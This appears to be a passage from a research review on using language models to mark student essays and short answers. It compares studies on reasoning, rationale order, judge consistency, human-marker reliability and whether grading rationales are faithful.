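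The largest change in Frohn's study came from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature to 1 increased kappa from 0.564 to 0.750 for Nano and from 0.668 to 0.756 for Mini, but barely changed it for the two larger models. Frohn does not explain the increase, and each of these figures comes from one verdict per criterion. Nano's gain is more than twice the largest gain from reasoning effort, so researchers who changed temperature and reasoning together could easily mistake one effect for the other.

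### Hidden reasoning is not a rationale

Frohn prompted the grader to give up to 25 words of reasoning before the verdict at every setting, including in the runs with no hidden reasoning. The study therefore has no score-only version. It measures how much hidden reasoning adds to a grader that already writes a short rationale.

A developer could use the same hidden reasoning in a grader that shows the student only a mark. Hidden reasoning could therefore improve graders that explain their marks and graders that don't by the same amount, without changing the accuracy gap between them. So if hidden reasoning makes marks more accurate, that is not evidence that writing a rationale for the reader does too.

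Hidden reasoning also complicates the difference between score-first and reasons-first graders. If a model reasons before its visible output, its mark can depend on that reasoning even when the score comes first. The rationale that follows might summarise the hidden reasoning or give different reasons.

### Asking for reasoning on essays

Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was clearly less accurate when they asked it for step-by-step reasoning. The model marked 1,500 stories by US students in Grades 6 to 8 on a 0–4 scale. Grade 6 students retold a story about babysitting from another character's point of view.

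The experiment used three kinds of prompt, each in a plain and a guided version. The guided version explained what the mark is meant to show about the student, what counts as evidence in the story, and how the evidence leads to a mark. The table shows QWK averaged over the three grades.

| Prompt | Plain | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Task and rubric only | 0.633 | 0.704 |
| With marked examples | 0.700 | 0.848 |
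| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.524 | 0.649 |

Compared with the rubric alone, step-by-step reasoning lowered QWK by 0.110 with the plain prompt and 0.055 with the guided one. It did worse in every grade. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps less when the model has no well-specified standard to reason towards. The smaller drop with the guided prompt fits that explanation, although reasoning still lowered QWK there.

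Part of the problem was that the model's marks bunched in the middle of the scale. With the plain reasoning prompt, it gave a 2 to about 59% of the stories, while human markers gave a 2 to 20%. A model that reasons step by step can find both strengths and weaknesses in almost any story, which may push its marks towards the middle.

However, the best prompt, the guided one with examples, also asked for reasons. It told the model to record its evidence and a rationale along with the score, and each of its five examples included the same kind of analysis. A grader therefore seems able to explain its marks and still agree well with human markers, at least when it has good examples to follow. The study doesn't show whether the same prompt would have done better or worse without the rationale.

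GPT-OSS-120B also has a hidden reasoning stage, so it probably reasoned even when the prompt gave it only the rubric. If so, the loss came from asking for more reasoning.

Results from GPT-OSS-120B may not apply to other models. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested it in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* on ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of about 25,000 essays marked from 1 to 6. With the full rubric, GPT-OSS-120B reached a QWK of 0.299, while Llama 3.1 70B, which has no hidden reasoning stage, reached 0.601. When the prompt gave only the scale, GPT-OSS-120B marked essays about 1.5 points too low on average, and its QWK fell to 0.117.

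Kucia and colleagues did not vary whether the models gave reasons, but they showed that other prompt changes can matter about as much. Giving Llama 70B the full rubric instead of a brief instruction raised its QWK by 0.068 on ASAP 2.0, where each essay has one overall mark, but lowered it by 0.086 on a collection with six separate marks per essay. If a prompt that asks for reasons also describes the rubric differently, the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

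*Are the Reasoning Models Good at Automated Essay Scoring?* (Yoshida, 2025) compared OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini with GPT-4o mini, which has no hidden reasoning. The models gave one of three marks to essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The reasoning models agreed less well with the experts than GPT-4o mini did. According to Frohn, their QWK was below 0.55, partly because the language models tended to give higher marks than the experts. Yoshida also found that marked examples helped the reasoning models significantly, while instructions to reason step by step had less effect.

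The three models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so this comparison can't show that reasoning caused the loss. Frohn's experiment is better controlled because it varies the reasoning effort within each model. It also tests newer models on an easier decision, whether each criterion is met.

### Putting the score first

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model should give its score before or after its explanation. They did this while preparing an experiment on a different question, for which they needed a model to rate hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2 on qualities such as fluency. Their initial prompts asked for the explanation first, but the model agreed better with human raters when they asked for the score first.

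The researchers give no figure for the explanation-first version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. With the score first, the model's agreement with the human raters was 0.62 for fluency and 0.78 for whether a text covered a given topic. Both are linear kappas, which penalise a disagreement in proportion to its size. The human raters were the researchers themselves, but they did not know which system had produced each text.

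The new order also reduced the output from about 150 tokens per rating to 10. Ten tokens leave room for little more than the score, so the model never had to write an explanation, though the prompt still mentioned one. The result therefore supports leaving out the reasons as much as putting them second. RaDME's results on essays were also better with the mark first, but its developers trained it separately for each order.

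### How reasons narrow the range of scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how a written explanation changes the probabilities a model assigns to the possible scores. They had four models judge chatbot replies, with and without writing a brief explanation first. Their main test set, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs of replies in which one is known to be better.

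In one version, the judge scored each reply separately from 1 to 9, and the researchers checked whether the better reply had the higher score. In another, the judge saw both replies and named the better one. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly, with a tie counting as half. The researchers used the average of each judge's possible judgements, weighted by probability, instead of the most likely one.

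| Judge | Separate scores, with reasons | Separate scores, no reasons | Choice between two, with reasons | Choice between two, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

Asking for reasons made all four judges less accurate when they scored replies separately. When they chose between two replies, it made the three smaller judges more accurate and GPT-4o slightly less accurate. Both tasks used the same replies, so the difference must come from whether the judges scored replies separately or compared them.

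Wang and colleagues attribute the loss on separate scores to a narrower spread of probability across the possible scores, as expected when a model follows one line of reasoning. Asking for reasons reduced the average standard deviation of scores for a single reply from about 0.8 points to 0.3 for GPT-4o, and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama.

Narrowing can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's scores narrowed more than Llama's but its accuracy fell much less. A stronger model's reasons may be right more often, so that committing to them lowers its accuracy less.

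The size of the loss also depends on how the developer turns the judge's output into a score. When judges scored answers separately, leaving out the reasons raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points across the four judges if the developer used the mean of the possible scores, but by only 1.4 points if the developer used the most likely score. Using only the most likely score already discards most of the information about uncertainty that giving reasons removes.

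The average beat the most likely judgement in 92 of 120 comparisons, which is consistent with the argument from expected squared error. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. When Llama gave no reasons, its most likely score was the same for both replies in 35% of pairs, and its average score picked the better reply in 69% of those.

Exam boards usually need whole marks, which would remove some of the benefit of averaging. Rounding the average to a whole score cut the gain over the most likely score from 7.1 points to 2.8 for Llama, and from 4.0 to 1.2 for GPT-4o. Rounding could affect QWK differently, since two students who deserve the same mark should get the same score.

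### Choosing the better of two answers

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, also used RewardBench, but with small Qwen 3 models that have a built-in reasoning mode. They kept the prompts the same and turned the mode on or off. Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points at all three sizes tested, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the largest model judged correctly.

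| Type of question | No reasoning | Reasoning | Rubric, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Harder chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 |

Reasoning used less than twice as much computation on average as judging without it. Instead adding seven worked examples to the prompt took about eight times as much and improved accuracy by only 4.5 points. Reasoning also made the verdicts more stable when the researchers swapped the order of the replies or added irrelevant remarks about who had written them.

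Safety is the category most like marking, because a good judgement depends on applying a written policy. A rubric without reasoning did best there, beating reasoning without a rubric by almost 8 points. Graders of student work usually have a rubric already, so they may have less to gain from reasoning than these averages suggest. The main results don't include a judge that used both a rubric and reasoning.

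The third study, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), measures how often judges contradict themselves. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and its instability score is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The answers in the easy set come from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all come from one good model and so are closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 judges, contradicted itself on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones.

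Feng and colleagues normally had the judges give reasons before a verdict. When they asked for only the verdict, many judges became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, but a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed the same or improved. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-120B became more consistent as its hidden reasoning effort rose from low to high.

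A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict itself. Feng and colleagues found that the more consistent of their 13 judges also made fewer errors on questions with known answers, but that doesn't show that whenever adding or removing reasons changes a judge's consistency, its accuracy changes in the same direction.

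They also had a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question, which reduced contradictions by 16%. Without a fixed rubric, the judge seemed to change its criteria from one pair to the next. Graders of student work already have a fixed rubric in the marking scheme.

### Prompts that simulate several markers

Some developers ask for more reasoning by having a model play several markers who discuss the work. In *LLM Agents at the Roundtable*, Jang, Moon and colleagues (2025) describe an essay-grading system with four simulated evaluators, such as a teacher and a writing coach. Each writes its own rubric with three traits, then gives a rationale and a score for each trait. The model then writes a discussion among the four, and a simulated moderator decides one overall mark.

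| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| One rationale, then a mark | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| Separate traits from a human rubric | 0.412 | 0.304 |
| Four evaluators and a discussion | 0.483 | 0.499 |

The table shows average QWK on the eight ASAP essay topics. With GPT-4.1 mini, the four evaluators produced nearly two-thirds of the gain without the discussion, which added the rest. Much of the benefit may come from judging more traits of each essay. Increasing the total number of traits from 4 to 12 raised QWK by 23%, while going from 12 to 20 added only 2.5%.

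Every method in the table produces reasons before the mark, so the experiment compares ways of reasoning and has no score-only baseline. The best result is also far below the roughly 0.79 that a trained score-only grader can reach on the same collection.

Feng and colleagues found that debate can make verdicts less consistent. When several copies of Qwen3-4B debated each verdict, the share of contradictory verdicts rose from 13% to 33% on easy pairs and from 39% to 65% on hard ones. A larger Qwen model also got worse on easy pairs but improved on hard ones. Combining different models' separate verdicts, without debate, usually gave slightly more consistent results than the best single model in the group.

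### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the judge compares replies or scores them separately. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, writing reasons raised Llama's accuracy by 5.6 points when it compared two replies and lowered it by 6.6 points when it scored them separately. When a judge compares two replies, it can cite a specific difference between them as a reason. A judge scoring a single reply has to place its impressions on a scale, and writing reasons may make it settle on a score too early.

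Judges also reach different conclusions when they score answers separately than when they compare them directly. Feng and colleagues checked how often the answer with the higher separate score also won the direct comparison. With GPT-5-Chat, the most consistent model on this test, the higher-scored answer won in 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones. The gains Jayarao and colleagues found in comparisons may therefore not carry over to marks.

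The effect of reasoning also depends on what the judge has to decide. Reasoning added 19 points on reasoning problems, where working through the steps can expose an error, but only 1 point on ordinary chat. A mark for a story can't be checked this way. Khan Academy's criteria fall somewhere in between, because a student's explanation either covers a required idea or does not, but the judge still has to interpret loose wording. Most short science answers are probably similar.

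But even when an answer can be checked, explaining the mark doesn't help if the reasoning is poor. On the reasoning problems in RewardBench, a brief explanation lowered Llama's accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored answers separately. Qwen's built-in mode, trained for reasoning, may check answers more carefully than an older model does when asked for a short explanation.

Stronger models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, depend less on written reasons when they compare answers. The pattern was less clear in Frohn's marking experiment. GPT-5.4 gained from hidden reasoning but its smaller versions did not, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well at every level of reasoning tested. These models were the newest in any of the experiments and date from early 2026. Later models could respond differently, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison before choosing a prompt.

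## Reviews of many studies and benchmarks with two human markers

In past studies of short-answer marking, decoders agreed less well with human markers than encoders did. But researchers had fine-tuned all the encoders on marked answers and only prompted most of the decoders, so the pooled results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. By 2026, prompted decoders agreed with GCSE examiners at least as closely as the examiners agreed with each other. These results help readers compare a loss of 0.10 in QWK with the disagreement between human markers, but they don't isolate the effect of writing a rationale.

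### Encoders and decoders in 890 results

In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Michael Hardy of Stanford University pooled 890 QWK results from eight studies of the ASAP-SAS answers. Each result is for one model, trained or prompted in one way, on one of the ten questions. Hardy found 75 papers that tested modern language models on these answers, but excluded 65 of them because they did not report QWK or did not cover all ten questions.

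Hardy analysed the results with a mixed-effects regression. This method estimates the effects of several predictors together, while allowing for the fact that results from the same study, model, training method or question tend to be alike. The predictors were:

- whether the model was a decoder
- its number of parameters
- the type of tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) and the size of its vocabulary
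- whether the question tested reading or science
- how well human markers agreed with each other on the question

Before fitting the regression, Hardy converted each QWK to Fisher's z, a scale that stretches out values near 1:

z = ½ ln[(1 + QWK) / (1 − QWK)]

The table shows the main estimates and what each would do to a grader with a QWK of 0.80.

| Change | Effect on z | QWK of 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|
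| Decoder instead of encoder | −0.39 | 0.61 |
| Reading question instead of science | −0.21 | 0.71 |
| Ten times as many parameters | +0.06 | 0.82 |

(The last row assumes that the regression measured size in base-10 logarithms, as Hardy's summary of the data does.)

Hardy reports in the abstract that decoders underperform encoders by 0.37, but the actual fall in QWK depends on the grader's starting QWK. The 0.37 comes from converting the coefficient of −0.39 back to the QWK scale on its own, which is right only for a grader that starts at a QWK of 0. A QWK of 0.80 is a z of 1.10. Subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.71, which converts to a QWK of 0.61, a fall of 0.19. A grader that started at 0.90 would fall by only 0.11.

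Even these figures are very uncertain. Hardy's main estimate is Bayesian, and its 95% interval would lower a QWK of 0.80 to between 0.41 and 0.74. Hardy also fitted six versions of the regression with standard methods, and in four of them the interval for decoders included zero. One of those four had the same structure as the Bayesian version, but its central estimate would lower 0.80 only to 0.74. Hardy then removed two studies with suspect data and fitted nine more versions, and the interval included zero in eight. Hardy advises readers to rely only on the direction of the coefficients, not their size.

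The benefit of size is even less certain, because it disappeared or became slightly negative in the nine versions that excluded the suspect studies. The type of tokeniser made almost no difference, and the benefit of a larger vocabulary tapered off.

The most consistent finding was that models did worse on reading questions. Hardy attributes this to decoders learning by predicting the next token, which may reward fluent wording more than understanding. But in the versions that tested for it, encoders lost about as much on reading questions as decoders, so the explanation seems incomplete.

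Questions that human markers found easy to mark were not reliably easier for models. On question 7, about a character trait, human markers had a QWK of 0.968 with each other, while the best model reached 0.734 and GPT-4 reached 0.495. Hardy found that models often accepted "frustrated" or "helping" as a trait, although these describe a passing emotion and an action.

### Architecture and training changed together

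Hardy's data contain 320 results from encoders and 570 from decoders. All the encoder results come from fine-tuned models, while 490 of the decoder results come from models that researchers only prompted. The difference is clear when the studies are grouped by method:

| Studies | Models | Results | Median QWK in each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four studies | Fine-tuned encoders | 300 | 0.69 to 0.76 |
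| Two studies | Prompted decoders | 420 | 0.45 and 0.63 |
| Ormerod and Kwako | Decoders, half fine-tuned and half prompted | 80 | 0.61 |
| Kim and colleagues | Both architectures, mostly fine-tuned | 90 | 0.72 |

Hardy's regression controls for training method but has little power to separate its effect from that of architecture. Of the four categories of training method, the one for ordinary fine-tuning contains only encoders, and the other three, which cover LoRA and two kinds of prompting, contain only decoders. When Hardy added training method to the regression, the interval for decoders widened to include zero.

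A comparison within one study suggests that training matters more than whether the model is an encoder or a decoder. On the ten ASAP-SAS questions, the Llama decoder that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned to output only a mark did at least as well as DeBERTa, an encoder, which averaged 0.76. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* reports an average of 0.63 on the same questions for GPT-4.1, which was not fine-tuned but had the rubric and ten marked answers for each possible mark in its prompt. Earlier studies reviewed in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) also found that fine-tuned BERT models beat GPT-4 and GPT-4o when the GPT models were only prompted.

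This result still doesn't separate the effect of using a decoder as the base model from the effect of writing text, because the fine-tuned Llama chose a mark from a fixed list. Hardy suggests that decoders may tend to write rationales that don't follow the rubric, but the regression has no predictor for whether a model wrote a rationale. The regression can therefore provide evidence of a penalty for decoders but not for explaining.

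The decoder penalty can't account for AERA's loss of accuracy either. AERA's base model, LongT5, is an encoder-decoder, which Hardy's definition groups with the encoders. The penalty is more relevant to comparisons of a fine-tuned classifier with a chatbot asked to mark and explain, but the chatbot might do worse simply because it has seen few or no human marks for the question. Mixtral and the DARS models had learned from thousands of marked answers, so Hardy's mostly prompted decoders are a poor guide to how much their architecture reduced their accuracy.

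### Studies of essay scoring

The evidence on essays is harder to pool. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the King's College London group), reviewed 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. It recorded QWK for 38 of the studies. The values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below the usual threshold of 0.70. Within one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 across models, prompts and sets of essays.

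The reviewers did not calculate an average because the studies used different measures, and some reported only their best result. They planned to record whether each study fine-tuned its model or experimented with the prompt, but gave up because this information was often missing or unclear. They left out encoders such as BERT, so the review cannot test whether decoders do worse than encoders. The review also describes a period that has largely passed, since about half the studies used GPT-4 and a third used GPT-3.5, while only five used Claude and three used Gemini.

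Agreement tended to be higher when the prompt included a detailed rubric and example essays. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that this is an impression from reading the studies, not from a systematic analysis.

### How closely a perfect grader could agree with human marks

No grader can agree perfectly with marks that contain errors, and some of those errors are simple slips. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes examiners who occasionally gave full marks to a blank answer because the box for a correct answer was next to the one for an unanswered question.

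Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, worked out how far such errors limit QWK. Uto treats each human mark as the sum of a true score and a random error:

X = T + ε

The true score T is the average mark that a large pool of markers would give. The reliability of a set of marks is the share of their variance that comes from true scores. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 3 and one marker's errors have a variance of 1. One marker's reliability is then 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, which is also the expected correlation between two markers. Averaging two markers' marks halves the error variance to 0.5, so the reliability of the average is 3 / 3.5 = 0.857.

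A perfect grader would output T for every essay. Its correlation with the average human mark would be the standard deviation of T divided by that of the average mark. This ratio equals the square root of the reliability, which here is √0.857 = 0.93. QWK is close to the correlation when two sets of marks have the same mean and spread, so 0.93 is also roughly the highest QWK the perfect grader could reach.

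Uto also calculates a lower target, for a grader whose errors are as large as one human marker's. That grader's expected QWK against the average mark is √(0.75 × 0.857) = 0.80. This is higher than the 0.75 between two individual markers because the average mark contains less error than a single marker's mark.

The numbers in this example are close to the averages Uto found for the ASAP essays. The table also gives results for ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, each marked on six traits.

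| Average QWK | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Grader as accurate as one human marker | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| One human marker with another | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT, score only | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger score-only grader | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The stronger graders are NPCR for ASAP and a system called MTAA for ELLIPSE. Their developers tested them on slightly different marks or splits of the data, so the comparison is approximate, but both appear to perform better than a single human marker and well below a perfect grader.

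On the ASAP scale, a loss of 0.10 would be serious. It would take a grader from 0.805, the level of one human marker, to 0.705, which is below the agreement between two markers. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between recent essay graders matter much less. AERA's QWK of 0.716 means that its squared disagreement with the human marks was 28% of the amount expected by chance, compared with 18% for Longformer, whose QWK was 0.816. AERA's disagreement was therefore about 50% larger.

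Human error also explains less of the automated graders' shortfall on short science answers. *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2024) reports a QWK of 0.93 between human markers on question 6, compared with 0.81 for the best ChatGPT-based method. On the same question in the 2023 experiments, Longformer and AERA scored about 0.10 and 0.12 below human agreement, but only 0.02 apart.

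Uto's method assumes that markers' errors are independent. If all markers overvalue long essays, averaging their marks doesn't remove the bias. A grader that ignored length would then agree with them less than the formula predicts, while a grader trained on their marks could learn the same bias and agree with them more than a fairer grader would.

### GCSE answers marked by two examiners

Hardy's decoders were mostly older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested newer models on 32,534 answers to mock GCSE exams from Medly AI, the company where Fox and colleagues work. Two qualified examiners independently marked every answer. The 328 questions covered English Language, mathematics, biology, chemistry and physics, and 44% of the mathematics answers included handwriting.

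Each model received the question, mark scheme and answer, along with an image of any handwriting. Fox and colleagues measured its average agreement with the two examiners, E₁ and E₂:

R_A = ½ [QWK(model, E₁) + QWK(model, E₂)]

They compared this with R_H, the QWK between the two examiners. They calculated QWK for each question and averaged the results, giving a six-mark question six times the weight of a one-mark question.

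The last column below is an estimate based on Uto's method. If two examiners have a QWK of R_H with each other, a perfect grader should have a QWK of about √R_H with either of them.

| Subject | Best model | R_A | R_H | 95% interval for the difference | Perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.04 to 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.92 |
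| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.83 |

The best model in each subject agreed with the examiners at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is possible because each examiner makes errors the other does not, and a model that stays close to their common judgement avoids many of those errors. In English, GPT-5.5's agreement with the examiners was nearly two-thirds of the way from their agreement with each other to the level estimated for a perfect grader.

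Small models often did as well as large ones, and the cost of marking 1,000 papers ranged from about $1 to $120. On English essays, the models differed mainly in how harshly they marked.

These models were not fine-tuned on the answers and were prompted to give only a whole-number mark. Fox and colleagues also turned off hidden reasoning, except in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they ran at its lowest setting. The results therefore make it hard to argue that decoders are inherently poor at marking, at least when they have a clear mark scheme. They don't show whether explaining marks reduces accuracy, because no model wrote a rationale. Fox and colleagues could test this by rerunning the same models with a field for reasons added to the output.

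The models' leads over the examiners warrant some caution. The English results come from only eight questions. Fox and colleagues also picked the best model in each subject after seeing the results, which slightly overstates how well those models did. And the two examiners may not be typical.

### Recent graders that write reasons

Other 2026 studies tested models that had to justify their marks. Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, used scanned exam answers from undergraduates at four institutions. Their models marked one criterion at a time, then justified the mark. The best model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached a QWK of 0.727 against the course examiner. When two more lecturers marked the same 291 criteria, QWK between pairs of human markers averaged only 0.551.

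By Uto's method, a perfect grader would reach about √0.551 = 0.74 against one of these markers, and the model came close to that. This is more likely because it had learned the examiner's personal habits than because it marks almost perfectly, since it was trained on the same examiner's marks. Tonmoy and colleagues make a similar point. The marks were also unstable. When three fine-tuned models each marked the test answers five times with sampling turned on, between 50% and 64% of the criteria did not get the same mark every time.

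AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had Claude Opus 4.6 mark a handwritten computer graphics exam in Arabic and English and write feedback. On 20 papers that AlGhamdi also marked, their total scores had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20. Claude was too generous by 0.68 marks on average, which a correlation doesn't measure. It did worst on questions involving drawings, and it sometimes gave credit for keywords when the student hadn't shown that they understood the concept. The study used too few papers and human markers to establish whether Claude matched examiners in general.

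Models did less well without reference solutions. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked 771 Durham University physics exam questions without them. Claude reached a QWK of 0.659 and GPT-5.2 0.608. University physics is also harder than GCSE science, so the missing solutions may not be the only reason for the lower agreement.

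In the widest comparison of current models, *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) asked 22 models to give essays a score and a one-sentence rationale. Eighteen open models marked 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, and four Claude models marked the first 50. The models had the rubric but no marked examples.

| Grader | QWK |
|---|---|
| Median open model | 0.481 |
| Best open model, GLM-5.2 | 0.604 |
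| Claude Fable 5.1, 50 essays | 0.748 |
| Two human markers | 0.745 |
| Fine-tuned models in earlier work | 0.78–0.80 |

Claude Fable 5.1 roughly matched the agreement between human markers, but with only 50 essays its 95% interval runs from 0.588 to 0.853. Among the open models, size only weakly predicted agreement. All of them bunched their marks in the middle of the scale, and 97% of their marks were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human marks.

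Rangel and Davalos then used 100 human-marked essays to calibrate the scores, which means learning where the boundaries between marks should fall. They tested each method on the remaining essays:

| What the calibration used | QWK |
|---|---|
| Average score from the three best open models | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone | 0.688 |
| Average score and essay length | 0.758 |

All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3. Calibration with length raised the mark to 4, closer to the human mark of 5.

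Rangel and Davalos conclude that poor calibration, not model capacity, limits these graders. But calibrating the models' scores without using essay length brought them only to 0.621, so much of the improvement came from length. Human marks correlated with essay length at 0.73, while the median model's marks correlated at 0.42. The human markers may have rewarded length itself, or longer essays may have been better. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to set marks that matter, because students could gain marks by padding their essays.

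A score-only classifier trained on thousands of marked essays can learn both the local marking scale and any preference the markers have for length. A prompted model that explains its marks has not had this training, so it may agree less well with human markers even if writing the rationale does not make it less accurate.

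## Studies of whether the rationales are right and faithful

Among the King's College London graders, those that marked more accurately have tended to give better rationales, but the main evidence is human ratings of only 30 cases. A grader can give the right mark for the wrong reason, and people and language models can miss this when they read the rationale. Accurate marks are weaker evidence that a rationale is faithful than that it is right. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the student's answer or the rationale and see whether the mark changes.

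### Human ratings of the King's group's rationales

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared rationales from AERA with those from Mixtral after training on thought trees and DPO. They recruited annotators through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Annotators needed higher education from an English-speaking country but did not need marking experience. The 30 cases came from all six datasets.

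| Judged correct | Mixtral with DPO | AERA |
|---|---|---|
| Key elements matched | 83% | 37% |
| Rubric applied | 97% | 67% |
| Mark | 83% | 50% |

With 30 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 93% for Mixtral's key elements and from 22% to 54% for AERA's, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Mixtral's marks and key elements were each right in 25 cases. AERA's marks were right in 15 cases and its key elements in 11, so at least four of its right marks came with wrong elements. AERA also invented evidence. One student wrote that mRNA "will send a message to tRNA", but AERA gave a point for a quotation the student had not written, "mRNA is sent to the ribosomes". Mixtral's errors came mostly from reading too much into an answer. For example, it credited one student with mentioning global warming because the answer referred to warmer water.

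AERA had done much better in its developers' own study a year earlier. Two computer science PhD students rated rationales for 219 answers, and Li and colleagues reported that AERA matched key elements correctly in 83% of cases and applied the rubric correctly in 94%. The two groups of annotators probably applied different standards. The 2024 sample also included the private datasets, on one of which AERA had failed almost completely, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 83% to 37%. If the 30 cases were spread evenly over the six datasets, 20 came from the public questions, and AERA's 11 successes would be only 55% of those 20 even if it got every private case wrong.

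The 2023 ratings also fit poorly with the marks. The table sets them beside AERA's accuracy on the full test set.

| Question | Key elements rated correct | Rubric rated correct | Marks equal to the human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 100% | 63% |
| 2 | 72% | 78% | 43% |
| 5 | 90% | 100% | 84% |
| 6 | 73% | 93% | 89% |

A grader that finds the right elements and applies the rubric correctly must reach the right mark. AERA should have done so on question 1 at least 92% of the time, but its marks matched the human ones only 63% of the time. The annotators may have checked that the student had mentioned each credited element without looking for elements that AERA had missed. Some of the human marks were also wrong. Of the four questions, AERA marked question 6 most accurately, but its key elements there got almost the lowest ratings, which suggests that some right marks came with wrong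 elements.

The two students agreed only moderately on the answers they both rated, with a kappa of 0.46 for key elements and 0.51 for the rubric. They agreed less on whether AERA's rationale or ChatGPT's was better, with a kappa of 0.33. Overall, they preferred AERA's in 54% of cases and ChatGPT's in 23%.

For DARS, the researchers did the rating themselves, on 20 answers from each dataset. Li and colleagues found that the critic gave wrong advice in 36% of cases, and that this advice led the reasoner to a wrong assessment in nearly all of them (34% of all cases).

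GPT-4 also compared the 2024 rationales in pairs. It preferred Mixtral's rationales after DPO every time, whether the alternative came from AERA or from Mixtral after fine-tuning alone, although it described some of the Mixtral pairs as identical. The prompt did not allow ties, and its template put the baseline first and the new rationale second. A bias towards the second text would produce the same 100%, so this result is no evidence that DPO improved the rationales. The prompt also included the human mark, so GPT-4 could favour whichever rationale reached that mark.

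### Right marks with wrong reasons, and the reverse

One answer on stretchy plastics shows how a right mark can hide a faulty reason. The student concluded that plastic B stretched most and suggested two improvements, leaving the weights on for longer and running a third trial. The human mark was 2, which the rubric gives for a valid conclusion and one improvement. Li and colleagues print rationales from three versions of Mixtral:

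| Version of Mixtral | Improvements credited | Mark the rubric would give | Mark given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all questions | Third trial | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned without question 2 | Both | 3 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned on all questions, then DPO | Both | 3 | 3 |

The version that had not trained on this question gave the right mark, but its reasons support a 3. It would count as a success on accuracy and the DPO version as a failure, though both credited the same two improvements. Li and colleagues saw no significant difference in quality between the two fine-tuned rationales and wrote that both rejected one of the suggestions, but only one did. A program that counted the credited improvements would have found the mismatch.

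The osmosis answer shows that a model with better average accuracy can still do worse on a particular answer. AERA gave it the right mark, 1, for the right reason. Mixtral with DPO, which marks more accurately overall, wrongly credited it with three key elements: osmosis, endocytosis and exocytosis. Mixtral's mark also didn't follow from those elements, because the rubric gives 3 points for three elements and Mixtral gave 2.

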